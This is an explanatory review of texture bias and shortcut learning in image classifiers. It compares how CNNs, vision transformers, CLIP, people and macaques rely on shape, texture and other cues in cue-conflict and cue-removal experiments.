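# Texture bias and shortcut learning: do vision models and people sort images by the same concepts?

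## How image classifiers and people sort pictures

Texture bias is the tendency of an image-recognition model to identify an object by its surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, where a person would use its outline. Shortcut learning is the broader phenomenon in which a model learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training pictures and others like them, but wrong answers once conditions change. Both drew wide attention in the late 2010s, when neural networks had begun to match people's accuracy on standard collections of photographs. Both also bear on the old question of whether two sorters who put the same pictures in the same piles are using the same concepts.

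### Learning from labels

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Most of the research uses the list from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people have labelled with 1,000 categories. Many of these categories are narrow, including "tabby cat", "Indian elephant" and over a hundred breeds of dog.

The network starts with random numerical settings, its weights. For each training photograph it turns its 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a formula, the loss, measures how far off they are. The usual formula is cross-entropy:

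loss = −log p(correct label | picture)

A network that gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that picture (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures.

The loss formula uses only the picture and its label, with nothing to mark where the cow is or separate it from the grass. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same pictures get the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this difference either. Engineers measure it on a random part of the collection that they set aside before training, which catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures. But because the split is random, any accidental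 link between cows and grass in the training pictures also appears in the test pictures.

### The families of models

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. In the first layer, this can be as simple as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so units deep in the network draw on larger regions of the picture. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN from 2015, is a standard test model in this research. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the common version ViT-B/16, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

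CNNs and vision transformers process pictures differently, and models also differ in what they learn from. Self-supervised models train without labels. DINO, for example, learns to give matching outputs for differently cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of one photograph. Even without labels, this training influences which features the model uses, because it penalises a network whose output depends on colour.

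Vision-language models are trained on images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions from 400 million captioned images. To use it as a classifier, researchers compare a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and take the closest match. Other vision-language models answer questions about images in whole sentences. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) compared several of these families, along with a network trained without labels on footage from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

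### Same answers, different rules

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 400 with a cow and 600 without. Every cow stands in a meadow, and none of the other 600 pictures has any grass in it. Rule A answers "cow" when the picture contains an animal with a cow's body. Rule B answers "cow" when grass fills the lower half. Both rules pick out the same 400 photographs and score 100%, so no statistic computed from their answers can distinguish them.

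Photograph 1,001 shows a cow on a beach. It counts as "cow" under rule A but not under rule B. The reverse would be true of a photograph of an empty meadow.

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its content is what about those things makes it apply. Within the test set the two rules have the same extension and different content. Across all the photographs that anyone could take, their extensions differ as well, and this is what brings the difference in content within reach of experiment: somebody has to find, or make, the picture on which the rules part. (Whether a follower of rule B has a poor concept of a cow or a perfectly good concept of something else is a question for philosophers.)

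Real collections are messier. If 8 of the 400 cows stood off the grass, rule B would still score 99.2%, and a rule that leaned mostly on grass but fell back on the animal's body for the odd cases could score 100%. So the question of which cue a network uses may well have a graded answer. ("Cue" here means any property of the image that can help to name the object.)

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects reports of real networks that failed to recognise cows in unexpected places, such as on a beach, and of a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

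### What counts as a shortcut

The same paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that passes the usual test, on fresh pictures from the same source as the training pictures, but fails when conditions change. Researchers call such a change between training and test pictures a distribution shift. Most possible rules for assigning pictures to categories are useless. Some give the right answers on the training pictures, and some of those also pass the usual test. Of the rules that pass, some keep working under a distribution shift, and the rule that people had in mind should be one of them.

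In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to sort by location. Sorting by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules fit those pictures equally well, though people typically go by shape. A network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A CNN could not have learned the location rule here, because its filters treat all positions alike.

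Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what somebody wants. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine people may want a machine to depart from the human rule if it does better that way. Rule B is not a shortcut for someone who wants a meadow detector. Relying on texture is not inherently a shortcut either. A zoologist who tells a jaguar from a leopard by its rosettes is correctly using surface pattern.

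A network that relies on a shortcut can still generalise. Standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although the patterns are new to them and some look like nothing in particular to people. This is extensive generalisation of a kind nobody intended. On ordinary photographs, the network's "guitar" category nearly matches the human one, but beyond them it includes a vast number of images that no person would call guitars.

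Psychologists had long before met this problem in animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn a maze by fine differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have very crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. This story comes from a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment. The experimenters had wrongly assumed that an animal that performs like a person must do so in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption", and they see it again in the belief that a network that recognises objects must be using their shape.

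### What people go by

The best-known evidence that people favour shape comes from children. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published an experiment in which a researcher showed a child an unfamiliar wooden object and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, the researcher then picked up seven more toys one by one and asked, "is this a dax?" Some had the original's shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the original's size and texture but a different shape. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues report in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that by about the age of two, children gave the name to toys of the same shape and not to those of the same material or size. Smith and her co-authors on that paper concede that the 1988 study's sample and statistics would not meet today's standards.

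In *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, Abdelrahim and Frank pooled 71 studies and found that the shape bias was robust overall but varied enormously between studies (I² was 0.95, so sampling error accounts for only about a twentieth of the variation). They found no clear change with age, and the studies included too few children who spoke languages other than English to say much about those languages.

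Some of the variation follows a pattern. When English-speaking children hear a non-solid substance called "some dax" instead of "a dax", they attend to its material. When an object has eyes, which suggest it might be an animal, English-speaking three-year-olds extend its name only to things that resemble it in several ways, including texture. Children learning Japanese do something similar at age two. This matters for comparing people with image classifiers because about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animals, and people don't sort animals by shape alone.

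Kucker and colleagues add that the shape preference governs a child's first guess about a new word. People can recognise familiar things in several other ways. They can tell a dog from its silhouette, or from a paw that sticks out of a blanket. Very young children rely on distinctive parts, such as duck bills, whiskers and wheels, before they learn to abstract an object's overall shape. The dax experiment is therefore an imperfect benchmark for a classifier. A child in the experiment compares new objects with one another, whereas a network in the standard test names familiar things from a fixed list, as Tartaglini and colleagues point out.

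The evidence on how people name familiar things is older. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that everyday categories have a privileged middle level, the basic level, such as "chair" between "furniture" and "kitchen chair". They asked 90 students to name pictures of 54 objects, and all but 23 of some 1,600 answers were at the basic level. Students used basic names even when their packet contained two kinds of chair, which the word "chair" did not tell apart. A group of 30 three-year-olds gave 270 names, of which 269 were basic. Even their wrong names were basic, such as "blueberries" for grapes. But Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used narrower names as often as basic ones within their own field.

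Objects in the same basic category have similar outlines. Rosch and colleagues traced objects from photographs, scaled the outlines to the same area, overlaid them in pairs and divided the shared area by the area that did not overlap. In 15 of 16 basic categories, members overlapped more with each other (shirt on shirt) than with neighbours from the same broader class (shirt on shoe). Moving to a more specific level, from "chair" to "kitchen chair", increased overlap much less. When the researchers averaged two outlines from the same basic category, students could name the result 78% of the time. These measurements show that outline carries enough information for everyday naming, but not that people use nothing else.

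ImageNet might push a network away from outlines because its labels are often more specific than basic-level categories. A classifier has to separate over a hundred breeds of dog, and if Rosch's result carries over, outlines are of limited help in telling them apart. Researchers who compare people with networks commonly merge the 1,000 labels into a few everyday categories, such as bear, chair and oven. This makes the answers comparable, but the network was trained on the finer labels.

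### The belief that CNNs recognise shape

Until about 2018, the common view was that CNNs also sort images by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this view the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. On this view, early layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones combine parts into a car. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that the network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category", and a review by Yann LeCun and colleagues described the layers similarly that year.

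Several findings supported this hypothesis. Images of what activates units in late layers often showed object parts. In a long series of experiments, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues found that CNNs and people judged shape similarly. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues gave CNNs a version of the children's task, and the networks grouped new objects by shape rather than colour. CNNs were also the best available predictors of activity in the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Some of these findings do not establish the full hypothesis. A unit that responds to wheels is sensitive to local shape, the contours within a small patch, but this does not show whether later processing depends on how the wheels and windows are arranged. Ritter's test set shape against colour, so it could not have revealed a preference for texture.

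Other results pointed the opposite way. In 2015 Leon Gatys and colleagues took the responses of a CNN's filters to a picture and kept only a table of which filters tend to respond together:

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, x) · F(j, x), summed over all positions x

Here F(i, x) is the response of filter i at position x. The sum discards all information about where things were in the picture, leaving a description of texture. A simple classifier using only this table lost hardly any accuracy. CNNs also still recognised pictures that researchers had scrambled into texture, destroying the overall shape, but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture.

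Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge then built CNNs that could use only small squares of the picture and could not relate one square to another. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the network's top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

So a rule that ignores global shape, meaning the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts, can classify most ImageNet images correctly, but this doesn't show that an ordinary CNN uses such a rule. The failure on sketches doesn't settle the question either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, because sketches differ from training photographs in many ways besides lacking texture. They therefore made images in which shape and texture suggest different objects, most famously a cat with the skin of an elephant.

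Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show whether networks and people sort images by the same concepts, for the same reason that accuracy on the 1,000 test photographs could not distinguish rule A from rule B. Answering the question requires tests of which cue networks and people follow when two cues disagree, and how much accuracy they lose when one is missing. If the results differ between networks and people, the next question is whether other training, or larger models and more data, would remove the difference.

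## Experiments that set shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each showing an object of one category with the texture of another, such as the cat with elephant skin. A network that labels that image "cat" has used shape, and one that labels it "elephant" has used texture. These images became the standard test of which cue a model favors, and much of the later dispute over texture bias is about whether the images and the score based on them are fair.

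### Making the pictures

The team started from 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant) and eleven are artefacts such as airplanes, bottles, chairs and ovens. The team also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these typically showed a patch of skin or fur. Many artefacts have no surface pattern, so the team searched online for pictures of many such objects together. The bottle texture, for example, shows many bottles side by side.

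The team replaced pictures until four CNNs trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified all 208 correctly. Without this check, a network might classify a conflict image by shape only because it could not recognise the texture.

To combine the pictures, the team used style transfer, which Gatys and colleagues had developed from their description of texture. An algorithm changes the pixels of an image little by little to make this sum as small as possible:

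a · (difference in F from the object photograph) + b · (difference in G from the texture picture)

As in that description, F is a CNN's filter responses and G is the table computed from them. Matching F preserves the layout of the object, and matching G imposes the texture. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two. Since G doesn't record position, the texture spreads over the whole picture, including the area that was white background.

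The team made five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. It left 80 of these out of the score because their shape and texture come from the same category (a bicycle with bicycle texture, for example).

### Testing people and networks

The study's nine experiments involved 97 people, but only ten of them saw the conflict images under neutral instructions. On each trial, a person looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then at the picture for 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 for the picture, but only 200 fits the total of 2.2 seconds per trial in its appendix.) A noise pattern then appeared for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process each picture in a single pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked people to click on the category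 they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them there was "no right or wrong answer".

The networks received the same images, and the team mapped their 1,000 ImageNet labels to the 16 categories. For people and networks alike, the score is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 150 of the 1,200 images to their shape category, 450 to their texture category, and the other 600 to neither. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%, because the measure excludes the other 600 images. A network that guesses at random among the 16 categories should choose the shape and texture categories about 75 times each, which gives it a shape bias of 50%.

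People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks followed texture more often than shape. A much deeper CNN, a wider one and a compressed one also had a texture bias, as did a CNN trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the neutral group had, so people seem to go by shape without prompting. Those told to ignore shape and click on the texture category still had a substantial shape bias.

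Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, adapted the task for children. They tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 on several kinds of altered picture, including the conflict images. The children answered by pointing to icons on a sheet, with no time limit. Like adults, they relied heavily on shape.

### What the textures contain

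Tartaglini and colleagues objected that the conflict images exaggerate texture. The material of a real object stops at its edge, as in the toys of the dax experiments, whereas style transfer also textures the background and partly hides the outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, explain why this might affect CNNs in particular. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, so a texture that is everywhere can outweigh a shape that occurs once. The network's answers would then reflect the amount of texture in the picture rather than an intrinsic preference for it.

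People saw the same backgrounds, though, and still answered by shape, so networks and people do differ on these images. The objection affects only the explanation for that difference. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from its background.

The textures also contain shapes. A picture of many clocks is full of dials and hands, and a network that outputs "clock" may be responding to those. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same throughout, and noted that such a region can still contain shapes at a very small scale. Burgert and colleagues add that the texture comes with its own colours.

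Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how cleanly style transfer separates shape from texture. They compared the accuracy of a range of CNNs and vision transformers, category by category, on the conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If the conflict images preserve an object's shape, networks should recognise the same categories by shape in those images as they do in silhouettes and edge drawings. This was mainly true for edges, not silhouettes, so the conflict images seem to preserve local contours better than the overall outline. Accuracy on the textures was also related to accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. A "texture answer" in this test is therefore best understood as an answer based on local patterns, which may include small contours.

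### Which cue people can recognise

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42% of the time. The researchers measured how far these raters agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If the raters used all 16 categories about equally often, a kappa of 0.29 means two of them gave the same texture label to roughly one image in three.

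Somebody who cannot tell that a surface consists of ovens has little choice but to answer by shape, so the human result of 95.9% partly reflects which cue people could recognise. The same difficulty could explain why people kept clicking on shapes after the experimenters told them to click on textures.

The networks instead had more difficulty with shape. Averaged over the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet labels matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues argue that a fair test of preference needs two cues of equal strength, which style transfer doesn't guarantee. But the same pictures favour shape for people and texture for CNNs, so a mixture that was balanced for one would be unbalanced for the other. That reversal is a difference between people and CNNs, even if "preference" is not quite the right word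 for it.

### The icons

The icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, and Tartaglini et al. and Burgert et al. both suspect that this steered people towards shape. A person who had noticed both the elephant's skin and the cat's outline then saw a grid with a cat's outline in it. The study of children also used icons, so it can't show whether they had this effect. In their own experiment with people, Burgert et al. replaced the icons with an alphabetical grid of written names and added a "not clear" button. But they used pictures with one cue suppressed instead of pictures with conflicting cues, so their results don't show how many of the original shape answers were due to the icons.

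The icons probably don't explain most of the preference, because people also favour shape in quite different tasks. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), people learned to sort objects in an unfamiliar, artificial environment. They focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the right answer better.

### What the score leaves out

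Shape bias is calculated only from answers that name one of the two categories, so very different networks can have the same score. The invented network above gave 150 shape answers and 450 texture answers. A network that gave 15 and 45 would also have a shape bias of 25%, although it recognised hardly anything. A network's shape bias can also rise when it gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

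Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. As the precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet, yet their shape bias on the conflict images rose, which made them more like people by the standard score. One likely reason is that random guessing gives a shape bias of 50%, so a network that starts at about 22% will drift upwards as its answers become more random.

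Another objection, raised by Kim and colleagues, is that restricting a network's answers to 16 categories distorts what it predicted. Suppose that a network gives its highest score to "jigsaw puzzle" for a bear with clock texture, and its fourth highest to "wall clock". The 16 categories don't include jigsaws, so the researchers record "clock" and count it as a texture answer. With the restricted list, Kim and colleagues' CNNs matched the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, up from 4% and 21% with all labels. However, ResNet-50's shape bias barely changed, from just under 20% with all labels to 22% with the restricted list. People could also choose from only 16 categories, which is an argument for treating the networks the same way.

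The results also depend on the network. On the restricted list, Kim and colleagues obtained 26% for AlexNet, well below the 43% that Geirhos and colleagues had reported. InceptionV3, another CNN trained on ImageNet, scored 50%. So even on the original images, not all CNNs have a strong texture bias.

### Separate pictures for each cue

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category, 6,000 in all.

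To make a shape picture, the researchers cut the object out of its background, blurred its interior to suppress the surface pattern, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cropped patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them. They then discarded pictures in which the intended cue was unclear. Sixty-six people classified the shape pictures with 99% accuracy and the texture pictures with 87%, and kappa rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

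The new measure uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of ImageNet labels:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rank of the correct label, summed over N pictures

Suppose the correct label comes 1st for one picture, 2nd for another and 100th for another. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be one in three, with no distinction between the near miss and the hopeless answer. Kim and colleagues calculate one sensitivity from the shape pictures and another from the texture pictures, and report both. A network that recognises neither cue can therefore no longer pass for one that recognises both. They also combine the two into a preference:

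shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The measure gives a low shape score to a network that cannot relate distant parts of an outline, as it should. This network, a CNN that Brendel and Bethge restricted to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, has a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. Kim and colleagues report the ResNet-50's texture preference as 0.49 (the figures in their table give 0.50), compared with 0.77 on the old images.

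The two sets of images measure different kinds of preference. In the old images, shape and texture conflict, and the network's answer shows which cue it followed. No picture in REFINED-BIAS contains such a conflict, and its shape pictures and texture pictures come from different categories, which the researchers selected because one cue was distinctive in each. ResNet-50's even score means that it recognises these ten shapes about as well as these ten textures, but it doesn't predict how the network would classify an hourglass covered in strawberry skin.

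On average, the CNNs' top answer was still correct more often for texture pictures (63%) than for shape pictures (46%), whereas people did better on shape. Part of the gap comes from networks like Brendel and Bethge's, which can hardly use shape at all. Deeper ResNets and InceptionV3 were more sensitive to shape than to texture.

### Keeping the texture inside the object

At about the same time as the original experiment, Baker, Lu and colleagues kept the conflict but removed the textured background. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), they filled 40 silhouettes with textures from other objects, giving a teapot the texture of a golf ball and a camel the texture of a zebra, for example. They showed the images to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and let it choose from all 1,000 labels.

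The network's top answer matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. The standard formula would give a shape bias of 56%, because it counts only the nine pictures where the answer matched the shape or the texture. For an airplane filled with otter fur, the network's top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". People in pilot studies named the shapes without trouble.

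Baker and colleagues could still compare the probabilities that the network gave to the shape and texture labels, even when neither came first. The texture label had the higher probability in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. The shape label was ahead for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. The researchers suggest that texture may be a better guide to animals, since a leopard's coat varies little while a sofa can have any upholstery. Animals also bend, which could make their outlines less reliable. Another possibility is that the network uses only local shape and artefacts have more distinctive parts. The studies of word learning found that people don't sort animals by shape alone either, but people had no difficulty with these pictures.

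Tartaglini and colleagues changed the background of the original conflict images in six steps, from full texture to plain white. They also replaced the naming task with a comparison closer to the dax experiment. Each trial had three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape as the anchor and one with the same texture. The researchers compared the network's internal descriptions of the pictures, taken from the layer just before its output, to see whether the shape match or the texture match was closer to the anchor. Every trial gives a result this way, so all of them count toward the score.

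A standard ResNet-50 matched by shape in 2% of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white background. A vision transformer, CLIP and the network trained on one child's head-camera footage reached 70 to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained with DINO came close to 100%. The researchers repeated the test with the original naming procedure for the networks trained with labels and found a very similar pattern, so the new task alone did not explain the change.

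One reason for caution about these figures is that even an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, looked strongly shape-biased. The matching shapes came from the same source photograph and lay in the same position, so many of their pixels overlapped. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved and resized the objects. All the networks still matched by shape more often than by texture, but the margins varied more. In a final experiment they combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures. This was the cleanest version of the test, because the untrained ResNet-50 matched by shape only about 50% of the time when the shapes were in different positions. Training on labels or captions made networks match by shape more often. Yet these trained networks did so less often than in the earlier experiments, and some preferred texture when the objects were large.

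### Objects with shading

A flat silhouette filled with texture loses part of the object's shape because it lacks the shading that reveals bulges and hollows. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) kept this shading by starting from 3D computer models of objects. They took 100 models from ten categories, pictured each from 12 angles, and covered every view with textures from all ten categories. They made two versions of each picture, one flat and one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other.

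The five networks tested were a vision transformer, a related model called Swin, and ResNet-50 with three kinds of training. On the flat pictures, the networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%. On the shaded pictures, they named the shape 46% of the time and the texture 19%. By the standard formula, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on flat pictures and 69% on shaded ones.

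The same study tested 125 students, who answered by pressing keys instead of clicking on silhouettes. They named the shape correctly in 87% of flat pictures and 92% of shaded ones, but the texture in only 56% of flat pictures. The students knew on each trial which cue to name, so their scores measure what they can recognise, not which cue they would choose unasked. This makes the comparison with networks inexact. Cutler and colleagues reply that even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would reach only about 61% on the flat pictures. People are therefore much better than the networks at recognising these shapes, even allowing for the instructions.

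Shading also helped people mainly with unusual views, such as an animal from behind, but helped networks more with typical ones. People recognised 95% of objects in typical views with or without shading, while for unusual views it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained 12 percentage points on typical views and 8 on unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form when its outline is ambiguous, whereas networks use it as another surface pattern, which helps most when it resembles the training photographs.

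In a further experiment they retrained only the last layer of the vision transformer, leaving everything it had learned about images untouched. Its accuracy in naming the shapes of shaded objects rose from 62% to more than 95%. The information about shape was evidently there already, but the network's original decisions had given it too little weight for this task. (All the pictures show the same 100 models, so the new layer may partly have learned those particular objects.)

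### Monkeys

The preference for shape that distinguishes people from networks may not be a general feature of biological vision. Neuroscientists often study the macaque visual system as a stand-in for the human one. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of categories using ordinary photographs, then showed them the images from the original experiment. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80 to 89% of the time. Conflicting textures had very uneven effects. For elephant shapes with chair texture, accuracy fell to 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The monkeys used shape less consistently than people did, though two animals are a small sample.

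*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) measured responses in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area critical for recognising objects. The study varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently, then used the neural responses to decide which of two pictures better matched a sample. The responses carried information about both shape and texture, but they grouped pictures more by texture than by shape, about as strongly as neural networks did. If the human brain is similar, people's preference for shape may arise at a later stage, from a texture-rich representation of the image.

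Monkeys can nonetheless learn categories that no single surface cue defines. *Visual Categorization*, an eLife commentary, describes a 2026 study in which Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues trained three monkeys on more than ten tasks, such as telling animate from inanimate things. The monkeys applied the categories to new pictures, and control tests ruled out reliance on one cue such as colour or fur texture. But the tasks did not set shape against texture, so these findings are compatible with the uneven results on conflict images.

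### What remains of the texture bias

The standard ResNet-50 appears in several of these experiments, and its results vary with the design:

| Experiment | Where the texture is | Task | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Whole picture | Naming | 22% |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Whole picture | Matching | 2% |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Object only | Matching | Slightly above 50% |
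| Cutler and colleagues | Object only, flat | Naming | 56% |
| Cutler and colleagues | Object only, shaded | Naming | 69% |

The same network's measured preference was 2%, 22% and 69% under different conditions, so the claim that CNNs trained on ImageNet generally prefer texture to shape is too strong. They prefer texture when it covers the whole picture. When texture stays within the object, ResNet-50 is roughly balanced or leans towards shape. The balance may also depend on whether the object is an animal or an artefact.

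The difference between people and networks has held up much better. On the same images with the same backgrounds, people went by shape, while the four original networks mostly went by texture. In Cutler and colleagues' experiment, removing the background and restoring the shading narrowed the gap, but it remained large. The exact human figure of 95.9% is less certain because it comes from ten people who answered by clicking on silhouettes and probably could not recognise many of the textures.

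None of these tests measures how much a network depends on shape or texture in an ordinary photograph, where the two cues agree. Burgert and colleagues point out that a network may follow one cue when the two conflict because that cue is more conspicuous, even if the network could classify images accurately without it.

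## Experiments that remove or rearrange cues

Researchers measure how much a network relies on a cue in ordinary photographs by removing the cue, or rearranging the picture so that the cue no longer helps, and recording how far accuracy falls. This reliance is different from the network's preference when two cues conflict, and part of the dispute over texture bias comes from confusing the two.

### Networks that use only small patches

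One way to remove global shape as a cue is to keep the photograph unchanged and build a network that cannot use global shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with their small-square CNNs, called BagNets. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which each draw on a single position. The final units of a BagNet therefore cover squares at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The whole picture is 224 pixels wide, so even the largest square covers only about 2% of its area.

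A BagNet scores every square separately for all 1,000 categories, then averages the scores:

score(category) = (1/P) · Σ score(category, from patch p alone), summed over all P patches

The network picks the category with the highest average across patches. Because this is a plain average, a patch's position and surroundings don't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

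Geirhos and colleagues report that larger squares brought BagNets closer to ResNet-50's 92.9%. The correct label was among the top five answers 70.0% of the time with 9-pixel squares, 80.3% with 17-pixel squares and 86.4% with 33-pixel squares. (Brendel and Bethge's own figure for the 33-pixel version is slightly higher, at 87.6%.)

The design also makes it easy to see which squares produced an answer. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because ImageNet's tench photographs typically show an angler holding up the fish. Beaks and fingers are small contours, or local shape, rather than textures, so the accuracy of BagNets doesn't show that texture alone is enough to identify objects.

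To find out whether ordinary networks work in a similar way, Brendel and Bethge covered widely spaced patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. For a BagNet, the effects simply add up:

change in score with all patches covered = Σ change in score with each patch covered alone

If a network relates the wheels to the frame, the two sides should differ. VGG-16 came close to the BagNet pattern for patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks departed from it further. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original pictures correctly, and still managed 79.4% after the researchers scrambled them into texture, although people found the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. The scrambling preserves statistics of a network's own filter responses, so it destroys less information for the network than for a person. This scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets. By 2019,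 there was good evidence that VGG-16 mostly added up local cues, and weaker evidence that ResNet-50 did.

### Taking cues out of photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also removed cues from the pictures. Their CNNs recognised objects just as well in greyscale as in colour. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings. Like sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings have the drawback of differing from the training photographs in more than their lack of texture.

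Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them by adjustable amounts. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale, and suppressed texture with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those that are close by and similar in colour. It smooths the fur on a dog but leaves the dog's outline fairly sharp, because the colours on either side of the outline differ too much to mix.

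To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid leaves large parts intact but changes their arrangement, so they used it to test global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts, so they used it to test local shape.

Twenty people classified the pictures after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. The results for people and networks are relative to their accuracy on the intact photographs:

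relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on intact pictures

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
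| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape, but only about 20% when filtering suppressed texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

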